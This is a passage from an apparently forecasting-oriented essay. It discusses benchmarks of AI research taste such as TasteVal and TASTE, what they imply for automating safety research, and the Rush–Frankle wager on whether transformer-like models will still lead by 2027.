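Research skill includes choosing experiments as well as predicting their results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments on eight open-ended AI research tasks, while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The comparison included 24 experts, with at least two on each task.

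In another test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 of these experiments. Assuming that each experiment would repeat the previous score gave a scaled error of 0.61, and random variation accounts for at least 0.21. Models have closed about half of the gap between these two figures, and will close 90% of it by October 2030 if the fitted trend holds. Models can therefore already search efficiently while still being fairly poor at predicting what will work.

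Two other findings are relevant to safety research. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring function on four tasks, the advantage of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though with so few tasks the drop was not statistically significant. Safety benefits such as interpretability are rarely easy to score, so models may help less with them. The strongest human experts also first measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a new seed.

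Other benchmarks measure opinion or popularity. For Anthropic's TASTE, experienced researchers labeled 92 comparisons between safety research proposals. Anthropic estimates that other researchers agree with 77% of those labels, which limits how much any model can learn from them. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tested whether models could predict which papers would gain citations, which is closer to forecasting adoption than whether a method works.

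These tools would change the staged forecast only slightly. Suppose a predictor were right 64% of the time about whether a safety benefit replicates, a figure taken from the test on unpublished ideas. A favourable prediction would raise the chance of replication from 50% to 64%, and the forecast for the activation function from 1.5% to 1.9%. It would not reduce the uncertainty about adoption.

### The Rush–Frankle wager

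The best-known public forecast about architecture is a wager between two researchers, Sasha Rush and Jonathan Frankle. According to Manifold's *Is attention all you need?*, a prediction market on the same question, Frankle wins if a "Transformer-like model" still leads in "most benchmarked tasks in natural language processing" on 1 January 2027, and Rush wins otherwise.

Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, asked Rush about the wager when it had more than four years left. Rush had taken his side partly because of S4, the forerunner of Mamba, and partly because he was optimistic that a small laboratory could still invent something radically new, but he expected to lose. He argued that very large models take years to plan, which makes developers cautious, and that chip designers would build hardware around the transformer, making alternatives even harder to try.

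The wording is ambiguous. Rush was unsure whether a diffusion model built from transformer blocks would count. A commenter on Manifold said Rush considers a mixture of experts a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Another commenter asked about models that combine attention with Mamba layers, which have since become the hardest case.

Kimi K3 would fail a strict definition that required softmax attention throughout, because most of its attention layers are linear. It could meet a looser one, because the rest still use softmax and the model keeps residual connections and feed-forward layers. K3 also isn't the leading model. At its launch in July, Kimi acknowledged that it trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT 5.6 Sol overall.

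The designs of the leading closed models are mostly secret. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reportedly loops some of its layers, but a looped transformer is still a transformer by any ordinary definition. For Rush to win, either the leading models would have to turn out to have no transformer-like structure, or the two bettors would have to agree that hybrids don't count as transformers and that hybrids lead on most benchmarks. With less than a month left, Frankle is very likely to win.

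Forecasters mostly expect transformers to keep their lead. On a Metaculus forecasting question opened in 2024, 19 forecasters give transformers a 98% chance of still leading on most language benchmarks, while an undated price on the prediction market Manifold was 64%. The gap may be due more to different dates than to disagreement, and the evidence supports a figure much closer to 98%.

Rush's prediction may come true even though his reason for it has weakened. Developers of very large models took architectural risks in 2026, but "Transformer-like" is broad enough to cover most of what they built. A forecast about a safety-motivated change needs more precise terms. A forecaster could ask, "By the end of 2028, will at least two developers have released language models with more than 100 billion parameters and stated in their technical reports that they used gradient routing in pretraining?"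 The forecaster would also have to specify whether modified versions count and whether an undisclosed design counts as a no.
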